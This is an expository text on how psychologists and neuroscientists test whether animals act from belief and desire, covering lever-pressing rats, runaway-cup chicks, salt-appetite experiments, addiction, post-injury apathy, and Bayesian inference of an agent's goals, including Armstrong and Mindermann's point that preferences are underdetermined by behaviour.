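*The evaluation of devaluation* offers the simpler explanation that many people in such experiments still want the snack. An experimenter cannot force people to eat until they no longer want the food, and some participants may be unsure what the task is for. Someone who keeps pressing after a weak devaluation appears to be acting out of habit even if she is pressing to get something she wants.

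### Making an action pointless

To test the belief criterion, an experimenter leaves the food as attractive as before and weakens the connection between the action and the food. The strength of that connection is

ΔP = P(O|A) − P(O|not A)

where P(O|A) is the chance of the outcome if the animal acts and P(O|not A) is its chance if the animal does not. Giving free food raises the second number and so reduces ΔP, a procedure that psychologists call *contingency degradation*. Griffiths and colleagues describe an experiment by Balleine and Dickinson in which rats earned sucrose by one action and food pellets by another. The experimenters then gave one of these rewards free, so that the rats were as likely to get it without acting as by acting. The rats did less of the action that had earned that reward, but not of the other.

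In *Controlling one's world*, Duan, Horst and colleagues (2021) adapted the test for marmosets, which are small monkeys. The animals touched a symbol on a screen to earn juice. In one example, a touch earned strawberry juice with a probability of 0.1, and free strawberry juice arrived with a probability of 0.067 in each second without a touch. The free juice reduced ΔP from 0.1 to about 0.03. In a comparison session, the free juice was still strawberry but touching earned blackcurrant, so ΔP for blackcurrant stayed at 0.1. The marmosets touched the screen less only when the free juice was the same kind that touching earned.

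The free strawberry juice might also have made the marmosets tired of strawberry, in which case the test would have measured desire after all. Their touching declined relatively early in the session, when they had drunk less, so this explanation is less likely but still possible. A design in *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* reduces the problem. The rats get free food during training and choose between two actions afterwards, when they receive no food, earned or free.

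Duan and colleagues then used drugs to briefly switch off small parts of the marmosets' brains. The marmosets normally touched the screen less when the same juice was free, but this difference disappeared when area 24, near the midline towards the front of the brain, was switched off. Switching off part of the caudate nucleus, a deeper structure that receives signals from area 24, had the same effect. With area 24 off, the marmosets touched more than usual only in sessions where touching had little effect, so the drug had not simply made them more active. They had learned the task long before, but they no longer used what they knew about the effect of touching to limit how much they touched.

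### Food that runs away

An *omission schedule* is a stricter test of the belief criterion, because the action now prevents the outcome. An animal that acts because it believes its action brings food should learn not to act.

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry chicks in a straight runway containing a food cup from which they had learned to eat. The cup moved whenever the chick moved, and in the same direction. For 20 chicks it moved half as far as they did, and for the other 20 it moved twice as far. Suppose a chick is a distance *d* from the cup and takes a step of length *s* towards it. The new distance is

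- d − s + s/2 = d − s/2 if the cup moves half as far
- d − s + 2s = d + s if the cup moves twice as far

A chick in the second group therefore drove the cup away by running after it. To eat, the chick had to walk away from the cup and let it catch up. If the cup started 7.6 centimetres away, it would draw level with the chick after the chick had walked 7.6 centimetres.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days. For half the chicks in each group, the visible surroundings moved along with the cup. Among these chicks, those whose cup moved twice as far reached it within a minute on 22% of trials, compared with 94% for the others. When only the cup moved, the figures were 35% and 99%. On a final set of trials in which nothing moved, every group succeeded at least 96% of the time, so the unsuccessful chicks had not lost interest in food or become too weak to run.

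Heyes and Dickinson used these chicks in their original argument. If a chick ran towards food because it believed this would get the food, a hundred trials should have corrected the belief. Hershberger thought instead that the chick intends to see the cup loom larger, and that its legs automatically work to close the gap between this intended view and the actual one. Reversing the effect of its steps makes the gap grow, as it would for a torpedo with its steering connected backwards. The two readings are compatible, because a chick can try to reach the cup without any belief about what its steps do.

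One of Hershberger's chicks found a way round the problem. It faced the side wall with its neck stretched, looking above the cup, and sidestepped until it was opposite a piece of glitter tape that marked the cup's position. Then it lowered its head and ate. It failed on only 6 of its last 60 trials. If it lowered its head too early and saw the cup at a distance, it chased the cup away like the other chicks, but soon gave up and went back to sidestepping. What the chick had learned about the result is a much more plausible explanation of the sidestepping than of the chasing.

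The philosopher Colin Allen and the ethologist Marc Bekoff objected that a success rate of about 30% might be enough to sustain the other chicks' belief that approaching works, just as people keep fishing with worse odds. Heyes and Dickinson replied with the record of a pigeon over 40 trials. The pigeon had learned to peck a small visual signal that regularly came before food. The experimenters then cancelled the food on any trial in which the pigeon pecked. The signal no longer predicted food, so the pecking died out. Once the pecking stopped, food followed the signal again, which restarted the pecking. The pigeon went through this cycle twice.

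Allen and Bekoff's suggestion cannot explain why the pigeon started pecking again. It did so because *not* pecking had worked, rather than because pecking had occasionally worked. A bird that reasoned from this experience would have concluded that it should not peck.

A better explanation is that pigeons peck whatever signals food. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes an experiment by Brown and Jenkins in which a key lit up shortly before grain arrived. The pigeons did not have to do anything to get the grain, but 68 of 70 pecked the key within 160 trials. According to *Animal emotion*, animal trainers have met the same problem in many species, including tame raccoons, whose natural ways of handling food kept interfering with the tricks they were supposed to do.

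Despite its record, the pigeon may have known something about the effect of pecking, just as a smoker may know that each cigarette makes him feel worse and still light another. But the belief criterion requires that the pigeon peck because of such knowledge, and it did not.

### Finding out what to want

An animal can also fail a test of desire because the experimenter has misjudged what it wants. Sucrose solution is both a food and a drink, so making a hungry rat thirsty instead should change how hard it works for the solution. Heyes and Dickinson report that in experiments by Dickinson and Dawson this change occurred only in rats that had already had a chance to drink the solution and eat food pellets while thirsty, though the other rats were just as thirsty.

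Psychologists call the missing step *incentive learning*, learning by experience what an outcome is worth in a particular bodily state. *Animal emotion* describes a similar result that Bernard Balleine obtained in 1992. Making rats hungry changed how much they pressed for an unfamiliar food only if they had previously eaten it while hungry.

Illness can work in the same way. Butterfill describes an experiment by Dickinson and Balleine in which rats pressed a lever for sugar solution, became ill, and then had no contact with the solution for a while. When they returned to the lever, they pressed as vigorously as rats that still liked the solution. Once they met the solution again, they avoided it and stopped pressing. Adams and Dickinson's rats, by contrast, pressed less even though they got no food during the test. The difference is that Adams and Dickinson had paired the food with illness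 several times. From the second pairing onwards, their rats were tasting a food that had already become unpleasant, so they discovered their aversion before the test.

These results suggest that a bodily need becomes a desire for an outcome in stages. The need first changes how a food or drink affects the animal that consumes it. By consuming it in that state, the animal learns what it is worth. Only then can the animal combine this value with a belief about which action produces the food or drink. Dickinson and Dawson's rats did not connect their discomfort with a well-practised way of getting a drink, which counts against Russell's description of desire as a discomfort that pushes an animal until something removes it.

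We can't conclude that foresight produces the desire. Remembering how good the solution tasted when it was thirsty has little effect on a rat that isn't thirsty now. Some effects of a need also don't depend on having tasted the outcome in that state, since rats that are suddenly short of salt will approach a cue for it at once. But approaching a cue is more like what Brown and Jenkins's pigeons did than like pressing a lever to get what it delivers.

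### What a failed test can prove

Allen and Bekoff also objected more generally that no experiment tests a single belief or desire in isolation. If an animal doesn't respond as predicted, the mistake may be in any of the experimenter's other assumptions. An observer who has only behaviour to go on must infer belief and desire together. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and offer the thirsty rats as an example. If an experimenter had made rats thirsty, seen no change in their pressing and concluded that they did not press intentionally, that conclusion would have been wrong. Heyes and Dickinson claim only that such tests are useful, not that any single test is decisive.

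Heyes and Dickinson are more worried about the opposite mistake, attributing beliefs and desires too readily. People could easily describe even a sunflower turning to the light or a mimosa folding its leaves in these terms. Such a description can never be shown to be false if its defenders can explain away every failed test. Heyes and Dickinson therefore want anyone who attributes beliefs to animals to say what evidence would make them stop.

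Allen and Bekoff's other main objection was that the tests take too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Bekoff and Allen (1997) explain in *Cognitive Ethology* that ethologists prefer to study animals in conditions as close as possible to those in which their behaviour evolved. Chicks in a farmyard, for example, do not encounter food that retreats at twice their own speed.

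Heyes and Dickinson reply that the strangeness is necessary. In a farmyard, a chick that approaches food by instinct and a chick that approaches because it believes this will get it food both get fed. Their behaviour differs only where approaching doesn't work. This is a good reason to use unnatural tests, but it does not fully answer the objection. Hershberger notes that altered visual feedback has produced similar runaway movements in people, though these were reflexes, and nobody would conclude that people never move on the basis of a belief. The looking-glass runway shows that the chicks' ordinary approach does not depend on knowing what it achieves, but leaves open what chicks might learn about scratching for seeds.

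Allen and Bekoff also suggested that beliefs and desires might be evident in behaviour that is not a means to anything, for instance when a predator uses a "search image" of its prey or a bee uses a "cognitive map". Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could tell that such a state represents something *for the bee*, not just for the scientist studying it, unless the state leads the bee to act in a way that makes sense given what the state represents. Natural selection can make behaviour look sensible whether or not the individual animal works anything out.

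Allen (2001) argues in *Intentionality* that scientists should compare many species before settling on a definition. Early chemists sorted samples of gold by colour, hardness and density. If they had defined gold by those properties, they would have prejudged questions that only atomic theory could answer. This is a reason not to treat the two criteria as the meaning of "belief" and "desire", but researchers can still use them as tests, since chemists needed their rough tests to find out which samples belonged together.

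### Acting for a reason without knowing it

Butterfill argues that if a rat passes every test, its pressing is purposive, but that this is only one of two kinds of purposive action. Some purposive actions occur because they are in fact a sensible way to get a result, even though the agent does not think of anything as a reason for them. Others occur partly because the agent sees a reason to do them.

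His main evidence for the first kind is the rat that is averse to sugar solution but keeps pressing for it. He argues that if associations controlled the pressing, the aversion should have reduced it immediately, so the rat must still have been pressing to get something it wanted. This does not follow, because a habit would also survive the illness, and the unpleasant drink could then suppress the habit as a punishment would. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which the animal learns the food's new value away from the lever and then presses less in a test without food. Punishment of a habit cannot explain that result, because no press has led to anything unpleasant.

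Butterfill's example of the second kind is Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger, Ayesha, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. His action has a purpose, but it is irrational by his own standards. Butterfill thinks that a theory like Millikan's cannot describe this case, because it identifies the reasons for an action with the conditions under which actions of that type normally succeed, and such reasons always favour the action. A defender of Millikan might answer that showing off has often impressed people and that Tom's knowledge failed to stop him. But that would make his overtaking an ordinary mistake, whereas Tom is acting against a reason he already recognises.

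If Butterfill is right, the two criteria are enough to show that an animal acts for a purpose, but not that it could take part in anything like Anscombe's series of questions. A rat that presses less for a devalued food responds to a reason for pressing less, but the experiment does not require it to recognise that reason as a reason.

### Passing one test and failing the other

A true habit should be insensitive both to what the action causes and to what the result is worth. Some animals are insensitive to only one of these, so an action that fails one test is not necessarily a habit.

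Griffiths and colleagues describe rats with damage to the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain. Rats with damage to its core no longer selectively reduce an action when its outcome loses value. But rats with accumbens damage still respond to contingency degradation, performing an action less when its reward comes without it. Duan and colleagues mention that damage to part of rats' orbitofrontal cortex also affects their response to devaluation but not to degradation. A person in this state would stop pressing a coffee button if coffee flowed without it, but after drinking three cups of coffee would still press for coffee as readily as for soup.

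These rats still have some desire, since a rat that wanted nothing would have no reason to press. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the accumbens lets changes in value influence what the animal does, but does not itself store what an action causes. An animal that fails only the devaluation test may therefore know what its action produces but not have applied the new value to it. It may also not have discovered the new value yet, as with the thirsty rats, or the food may never have lost its value.

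The opposite pattern is probably common in nature. Hershberger's chicks were hungry, and well-fed chicks probably would not have chased the cup as hard. If so, the chasing depended on the chicks' desire for food but not on knowledge of what chasing achieved. Such an animal can strive for food, and usually gets fed by doing so, but it does not use its movements as a means to food the way a rat uses a lever.

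An animal that fails only the belief test can therefore still reveal what it wants by how it acts, but one that fails the devaluation test may not, because its action no longer changes when its desires do. A rat with a strong habit may press a lever for a pellet and then refuse to eat it, and the refusal is better evidence of what the rat wants than the pressing.

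## Wanting and expecting separated in the brain

Rats that learn to dislike a food usually stop working for it. Their wanting follows what they have learned to expect, so it is hard to tell whether wanting is anything more than expecting something good. The two would be separate in an animal that suddenly wanted something it had only ever found disgusting. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes such a case with salt.

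### A lever that meant salt

Robinson and Berridge fitted each of twelve rats with a tube for squirting liquid into its mouth. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then the rat got a squirt of salt solution three times as strong as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by neither. The rats could not cause or prevent the squirts. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

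After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that produced a strong appetite for salt by the next day. The rats had never been short of sodium before. The levers then appeared without any liquid. The first time the rats saw the salt lever in this state, they approached it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it, although salt that strong had always tasted disgusting to them. They treated the other two levers as before, so the drugs had not just made them more active or more attracted to levers in general.

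Later that day the rats received the salt again, and they licked their paws and put out their tongues as they did for sugar. Tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive than it had already become. Some days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, the lever lost much of its attraction, though they had not tasted the strong solution since.

The rats approached the salt lever before they had tasted salt during the shortage, so they did not want only what experience had taught them was good. Their wanting changed although they had learned nothing new, which fits McDougall's claim that ideas alone do not move us. They still ignored the lever that signalled nothing, so the shortage did not make them approach everything. Brain activity in a separate group of rats followed a similar pattern. It rose most in the nucleus accumbens, where the increase was largest when the rats were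 short of salt and had the salt lever.

Berridge (2023, *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*) uses the salt experiment against theorists who define desire as the prediction of gain. He argues that desire and prediction usually coincide because people mostly want what they expect to like, but that they are separate processes with different mechanisms in the brain. He adds a second laboratory case, in which animals want what they predict will hurt, and concludes that an outcome can be wanted even when it is both remembered and predicted to be bad. The salt experiment supports the claim about memory but gives less support to the claim about prediction, because a rat can remember salt as disgusting without predicting that it will be disgusting now.

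### Rescaling a learned value

Berridge's name for this kind of wanting is *incentive salience*, the power of a reward, or of a cue for it, to attract attention and draw an animal towards it. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, propose that the brain works it out afresh at each encounter from two things, the value the cue acquired in training and the present state of the body. For a cue whose outcome follows directly, and whose value can change from bad to good, the formula is

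wanting = V + ln κ

Here V is the learned value, and κ (kappa) is a positive number representing how the body's state affects wanting for that outcome. If the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1. Since ln 1 = 0, wanting then equals the learned value.

In one simulation, a lever that signals a disgusting taste acquires a value of about −1.3. If a shortage of sodium raises κ to 5, wanting becomes −1.3 + ln 5 ≈ 0.31, and the rat approaches the lever. If κ rises only to 2, wanting is about −0.61, and the rat still avoids the lever, though less strongly. The learned value stays at −1.3 throughout, so the rat avoids the lever again when κ returns to 1.

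Zhang and colleagues use multiplication instead for states that strengthen or weaken a desire without reversing it. Multiplication would not work here because a κ of 5 would turn −1.3 into −6.5, and a rat short of salt would flee even faster. A negative κ would fix the sign but reverse the ranking of solutions, making the nastiest the most attractive.

Zhang and colleagues describe another experiment that tries to separate wanting from prediction and pleasure. Rats learned that one cue came first, then another, then sugar. The first cue was the most informative because it predicted everything that followed, but the rats poked their noses into the sugar dish much more during the second. Amphetamine, which stimulates the dopamine system, increased the response of neurons in the ventral pallidum mainly to the second cue. If the drug had strengthened prediction, the response to the first cue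 should have grown most, and if it had strengthened pleasure, the response to the sugar should have. The design is clever, but it assumes that these neurons respond in distinguishable ways to the most informative cue, the most attractive cue and the sugar.

The model's weak point is κ. Dayan and Berridge (2014) acknowledge in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the formula describes how wanting changes but not how the brain changes it. The formula doesn't set κ in advance, so a theorist can choose 5 because the rats approached, much as McDougall could always add another instinct.

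The learned value also doesn't specify which outcome the lever signals. Suppose another lever had signalled a bitter drink and had also acquired a value of −1.3. A shortage of sodium should make the salt lever attractive but not the bitter one, and the value alone can't explain that difference because it is the same for both. The rat must therefore have learned that the lever signalled *salt*, not only that it signalled something bad.

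### What the rats may have predicted

Dayan and Berridge draw the same conclusion. They distinguish *model-free* learning, which stores a running estimate of how good things have been after a cue, from *model-based* learning, which represents what is coming and calculates its value. The salt experiment is a serious problem for theories in which cues have only stored values, and Dayan and Berridge think explaining it requires a simple form of model-based prediction.

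Need-based learning models show how a prediction could produce the rats' behaviour. In Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, the reward from a drink is the amount by which the animal expects it to reduce a bodily need:

reward = D(H) − D(H + K)

H is the present level of sodium, K is the amount the animal expects the drink to add, and D is the *drive*, which grows with the distance from the ideal level. Suppose D is the square of that distance, the ideal level is 10, and K is 2. The drink would take a rat at 10 up to 12, raising its drive from 0 to 4, so the reward would be −4. It would take a rat at 4 up to 6, lowering its drive from 36 to 16, so the reward would be +20. A rat that connects the lever with saltiness, and saltiness with sodium, could therefore predict a good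 result it had never experienced.

Duriez and colleagues fitted their model to a different experiment, in which rats short of sodium chose between salt solutions. Their simulated rats preferred sodium to potassium and liked lithium as much as sodium, as real rats do, probably because lithium and sodium taste alike to them. But the simulated rats revise the value of an action only after performing it, so they would not reverse their behaviour the moment a lever appeared. To explain an immediate reversal, the model has to recalculate the value when the cue arrives. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* comes closer to this by using a utility that depends on the animal's present need, and applies it to cases where the animal has had no chance to relearn.

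A need-based model also has to explain why a rat that has never lacked sodium expects a salty taste to help. Duriez and colleagues assume that this expectation is partly innate, but rats could equally have an innate desire for saltiness when they are short of sodium. An experimenter might test between these explanations by giving such rats a harmless drink that tastes salty but contains no sodium. The drink should gradually lose its appeal if the rats value the taste because they predict its effect, but stay appealing for as long as the shortage lasts if they simply want the taste.

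When the salt lever appeared during the shortage, more than 80% of the rats made the licking movements that rats make to pleasant tastes, before they had received any salt. They seem to have anticipated something good, which makes them a poor example of animals wanting what they predict to be bad. Berridge could reply that the wanting may have started first, because the rats approached the lever within seconds, whereas the licking came near the end of the lever's time in view.

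A rat's brain may also contain more than one estimate of what salt is worth. In other experiments that Robinson and Berridge mention, rats newly short of sodium had to taste salt again in that state before they would perform actions that had earned it, the same incentive learning that thirsty rats need. The shortage could make a cue attractive without helping these rats choose an action. One explanation, which Dayan and Berridge report, is that the part of the brain that plans actions works out the new value, but this estimate is so uncertain that old habits prevail until the rat has tasted the salt.

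Any foresight involved in the salt lever experiment may be very simple. According to Dayan and Berridge, even rats without a neocortex can revalue what they have learned about salt when they run short of it. Pavlov thought that a cue takes over some of the properties of what it signals, and pigeons do peck a key differently depending on whether it signals food or water. An animal could respond like this without imagining any future event. So the experiment separates wanting from the stored record of how good something has been, but not from every kind of anticipation.

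### Wanting a drug without expecting to enjoy it

Drug addiction may be a clearer case, because people can say what they expect. Berridge and Robinson, in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, hold that addiction is essentially an excessive growth of wanting. Repeated heavy use of drugs such as cocaine makes the dopamine system overreact to cues for the drug, while the pleasure of taking it depends on other, more fragile circuits. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, κ for the drug stays high. Someone who has quit may then feel a powerful urge on seeing her former dealer, even though withdrawal ended long ago and she thinks the drug would be neither very pleasant nor worth taking.

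Such a person also has a desire not to take the drug. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) therefore distinguishes the urge that a cue triggers from the *cognitive* desire that goes with a person's considered goals. On his account, the two usually support each other but can conflict in addiction.

Some of the evidence comes from people. Berridge cites research in which cocaine users worked for injections of the drug, and chose them over salt water, even when the dose was too weak for them to feel any effect. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* reports that blocking people's dopamine receptors, or lowering their dopamine through diet, made them want less of a food or drug but rate its pleasure as highly as before. According to *"Wanting" versus "needing" related value*, pictures of cigarettes lead smokers to smoke more even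 after they have smoked as much as they wanted.

These findings separate wanting from pleasure or need more clearly than they separate it from expectation. A cocaine user who feels nothing from one injection may still expect something from the next. Smokers who respond to a picture may expect to enjoy the cigarette. Researchers could test this better by asking users, just before a cue appears, how much they expect to enjoy the drug, and then measuring how hard they work for it. If the cue increased their effort while they still expected little pleasure, expected pleasure could not explain the effort. Many people with addictions describe such cravings, but they may be reporting what they think on reflection rather than what they expect while craving.

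Defenders of prediction can also argue that while the user sincerely says the drug will disappoint her, some process in her dopamine system keeps predicting a large reward without her being aware of it. This is possible, but if years of disappointment never correct the prediction, it behaves much more like a desire than a belief. *The Addict in Us all* argues directly that dopamine produces desires. If experimenters raise a rat's dopamine while it eats a particular food, the rat acquires a lasting desire for that food, and there is no need to suppose it has come to believe the food will do it any good.

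It is less certain how common the separation is outside addiction. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning* associates it mainly with drugs and disorders that interfere with dopamine, and treats it as an exception to the normal case, in which wanting works by changing how rewarding something is.

### People who start almost nothing

Some people with brain injuries have the opposite problem. They can understand a task and carry it out when asked, but left alone they do almost nothing. The neurologist Dominique Laplane called this *loss of psychic self-activation*. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* (Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens, 2020) describes such people as having hardly any initiative, speech or spontaneous movement, and little interest in things they used to care about. Patients report a feeling of mental emptiness. Doctors have mostly linked the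 condition to damage on both sides of the brain in the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the putamen and the pallidum.

*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine et al., 2019) follows one patient, LD, for three years. He was a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose circulation collapsed after a heroin overdose. When he came out of a coma fifteen days later, he did not speak or start any activity unless someone stimulated him. His voice was faint, but he could raise it for a while when asked. When asked about his feelings, he said he had none, but thought he might have some if he experienced something exceptionally intense. Levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, made no difference.

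LD's motivation and thinking then recovered separately. Between 15 and 36 months after the overdose, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%. He chose films to watch, went shopping regularly and said that he was dreaming again. His memory and ability to organise his thoughts improved much less. At 36 months he could recall 3 words from a list after a delay, when about 14 would be normal, and he still depended on other people to plan anything complicated.

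Therefore, not all of his reasoning was intact while his drive was missing, but some of it was. At 15 months he scored 99 on a test of abstract patterns, where the average is 100. At 36 months, with much of his drive restored, he scored 92.

Scans showed that the damage was mostly in the upper part of the basal ganglia. It largely spared the lower part, which includes the nucleus accumbens, the region that responded strongly in the rats with the salt lever. Riveros and colleagues think that the lower circuits serve motivation and the upper ones planning and control, and that LD's lower circuits were impaired but not destroyed, so they could recover. They also mention two earlier patients who fit this division. One with damage to the lower pallidum lost initiative but not planning ability, and one with damage to the upper pallidum showed the reverse.

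A handful of patients cannot establish such a map. LD's brain had been deprived of oxygen, blood flow was low in both frontal lobes, and Riveros and colleagues had no later functional brain scan to show that the lower circuits had recovered. His movements also became quicker and better coordinated over the same period, which would have made shopping easier regardless of any change in his motivation.

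### Desire, effort or anticipation

Weaker desire, lower expectation or a greater sense of effort could each keep a person in a chair, and an onlooker who sees only what she does cannot tell which is at fault. Suppose a walk is worth 10 to her, she gives it a 0.9 chance of going well, and the effort counts 4 against it. The walk is worth 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 on balance, so she goes. If the effort comes to feel like 10, the balance is −1 and she stays in, though she wants the walk as much as before and is just as confident that it would go well.

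Palmisano and colleagues report evidence for more than one of these faults. When the brain makes less dopamine, people become less sensitive to rewards in making decisions, and when dopamine rises, they become more willing to make an effort. These results concern apathy and low motivation in general, so they don't show which fault LD had. Ratings of his indifference and his lack of drive improved by about the same amount. This suggests that he had stopped caring, but the ratings can't rule out that everything had come to seem too much effort.

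Other people with brain injuries clearly still want things. Palmisano and colleagues describe patients who talk about their plans and know what they would like to do, yet cannot get started. Buckle, Poliakoff and Gowen (2023), in *The blind men and the elephant*, report similar accounts from autistic people, who say they sometimes cannot act even when they are physically uncomfortable or face serious consequences. Buckle and colleagues argue that starting an action takes planning, motivation and the ability to move, and that observers too often blame motivation when the problem is planning or the ability to move.

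These people are hard to explain with James's theory that the idea of an action produces the action unless another idea interferes. They have the idea, want to act on it, and describe no competing thought. Patients with mental emptiness fit the theory better because they have few ideas to act on, and a prompt may work by giving them one.

But a prompt like "Put on your coat" gives a patient both an idea of what to do next and a reason to do it, since somebody has asked. A doctor could try to separate these effects by mentioning an opportunity without making a request, for instance by remarking that a film is on at eight. If the patient goes to see it, he was probably failing to think of things to do. If he agrees that he would enjoy it but stays where he is until someone tells him to get up, he can anticipate the pleasure but has trouble caring enough about it or getting started.

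## Working out an agent's aims from its behaviour

An observer watching an animal, a baby or a stranger across the street often can't ask about their aims and has only behaviour to go on. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, explains that the observer then has to infer belief and desire together, because we can tell from behaviour what an animal wants only if we assume something about what it thinks, and vice versa.

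An observer who can attribute any belief and any desire to an agent can explain any behaviour. An animal that climbs a tree might want to get warm and think there is a fire up there, or it might be hungry and think the treetop is edible. In *How to read minds in behavior*, Bennett (1991) imagines someone claiming that an animal screamed because it wanted to eat an eagle and thought the scream would make the eagle drop dead, which is absurd but consistent with the animal's behaviour.

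### Two boxes

Suppose one of two boxes holds an apple and the other a pear. An agent will open the box that it thinks holds the fruit it wants. An observer assigns a probability of 0.7 to the agent wanting the apple and 0.3 to it wanting the pear. She doesn't know which fruit it expects to find in each box, so she assigns 0.5 to it thinking the apple is in the left box. She also assumes that what it wants is independent of where it thinks each fruit is.

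The agent goes left. Two combinations would have led it there:

- It wants the apple and thinks the apple is on the left: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.
- It wants the pear and thinks the pear is on the left: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

The probability that the agent wants the apple is still 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7. Watching it go left a hundred times would not change this, as long as its wants and beliefs stayed the same.

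The observer now puts the probability that the agent thinks the apple is on the left at 0.7, up from 0.5, because she started with a better idea of what it wanted than of what it thought. She also knows that if it wants the pear, it must think the pear is on the left.

Suppose she had earlier seen the agent look into the left box and find the pear. When it goes left, she can conclude that it wants the pear. If she had only glimpsed this and was 0.8 sure that the agent thought the pear was on the left, the probability that it wants the apple would fall to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or about 0.37. How much she learns about the agent's desire depends on how much she already knows about its foresight.

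Bennett solves the general problem in a similar way. An observer can form a theory of what an animal is likely to believe, given what its senses have been exposed to. She can also assume that its desires stay the same, change slowly, or change for reasons she can see, as when it has just eaten its fill. If an animal climbed the tree for warmth, it should have had some sign of a fire, and it should seek out warm places on other cold days. If its desires changed quickly and without outward signs, nobody could predict or explain what it did. Heyes and Dickinson's tests let an experimenter control the same two constraints.

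### Planning in reverse

An observer who knows what an agent believes must still infer its aim from its movements. She can't always do this by association, expecting whatever has usually followed such movements. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, give an example in which a friend pours hot coffee from one cup into another, washes the empty cup, pours the coffee back, washes the other cup, and keeps going. You have never seen anyone do this, but you can work out that she is cooling the coffee, because this is a good way to cool it.

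Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turn this kind of reasoning into a calculation. The observer has a model of how an agent with a given goal would plan, and runs it backwards using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is how likely an agent with that goal would be to act this way, and the second is how likely the goal was to begin with.

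Suppose an agent faces a wall with a gap in it, with places A and B on the other side. Getting to B takes 10 units of effort through the gap and 12 around the wall, while getting to A takes 11 through the gap and 10 around. The agent takes each route with a probability proportional to exp(−β × effort), where β measures how reliably it picks the easier one. If β is 1, an agent heading for A goes around the wall with a probability of 0.73, and an agent heading for B does so with a probability of 0.12. If A and B were equally likely at first, seeing the agent go around raises the probability that it is heading for A to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or about 0.86. If β is 0.5, the probability rises only to about 0.70, because an observer who thinks the agent is more erratic can learn less from the route it takes.

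Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through mazes and told them that the dot was an alien heading for one of three marked places. The animations paused so that people could rate how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the predictions of a model in which the agent occasionally changes its goal, and 0.82 with those of a model in which the goal stays fixed.

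These figures make the theory look better supported than it is, because a crude rule based only on the agent's latest step reached 0.96. Better evidence comes from a few cases in which the dot went around a wall instead of through the gap and then took steps that suited A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as inverse planning predicts, whereas the crude rule made them about equally likely. People evidently took into account a route that the dot could have used but didn't.

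The model avoids Bennett's problem by assuming that the agent knows the whole maze. Bennett thinks two-year-olds do much the same, predicting what someone will do from what they think that person wants and from the children's own beliefs about the world.

### Any aim can fit any behaviour

An agent's behaviour has far more possible explanations if its planning may also be faulty. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. They divide a person into a *reward function*, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes, including her false beliefs.

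Any reward function is provably compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, if an agent always opens the box with the apple, at least four explanations fit its behaviour.

| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Apples | It takes the best means to what it wants. |
| To avoid apples | It takes the worst means to what it wants. |
| Nothing | It makes these movements whatever it wants. |
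| To make exactly the movements it makes | It does what it wants. |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more observation would not help to identify its aims. But which aims we attribute to the agent matters to anyone who wants to give it a present.

A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the last three, though they may seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, in any reasonable programming language, that produces an explanation. Adding two minus signs to a program for the first explanation, one to the wants and one to the planning, turns it into a program for the second. The third and fourth need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, and every explanation has to contain enough information to generate that behaviour.

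Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to say how far each bias distorts her choices. For example, when people have just thought about the last digits of their social security number, those digits affect how much they will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, because a full description of someone's behaviour also has to reproduce such quirks, and the shortest way to do that might be to describe what she really wants and how she goes wrong. But even if the conjecture is false, the reversed explanation is still about as short as the sensible one.

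### What breaks the tie

Observers therefore need assumptions that they cannot get from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. The most obvious is that agents mostly do what serves their wants, and Bennett's triangle of belief, desire and behaviour depends on it. This assumption rules out interpreting an agent as choosing the worst means to its ends or as wanting nothing, but it still allows the interpretation that the agent wants only to make the movements it makes, since such an agent would succeed every time. To exclude that interpretation, observers must also assume that agents want outcomes, which they can reach by different movements in different circumstances.

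Perfect rationality is too strong an assumption, so researchers often assume that agents make random errors, as Baker and colleagues do with β. However, many human errors are not random. If a man resolves every morning to stop eating crisps and eats a packet every night, an observer who treats his lapses as random will soon conclude that he wants crisps most of all. Some researchers have therefore modelled particular weaknesses, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferred these together with the person's wants, but this works only for the weaknesses they thought to include.

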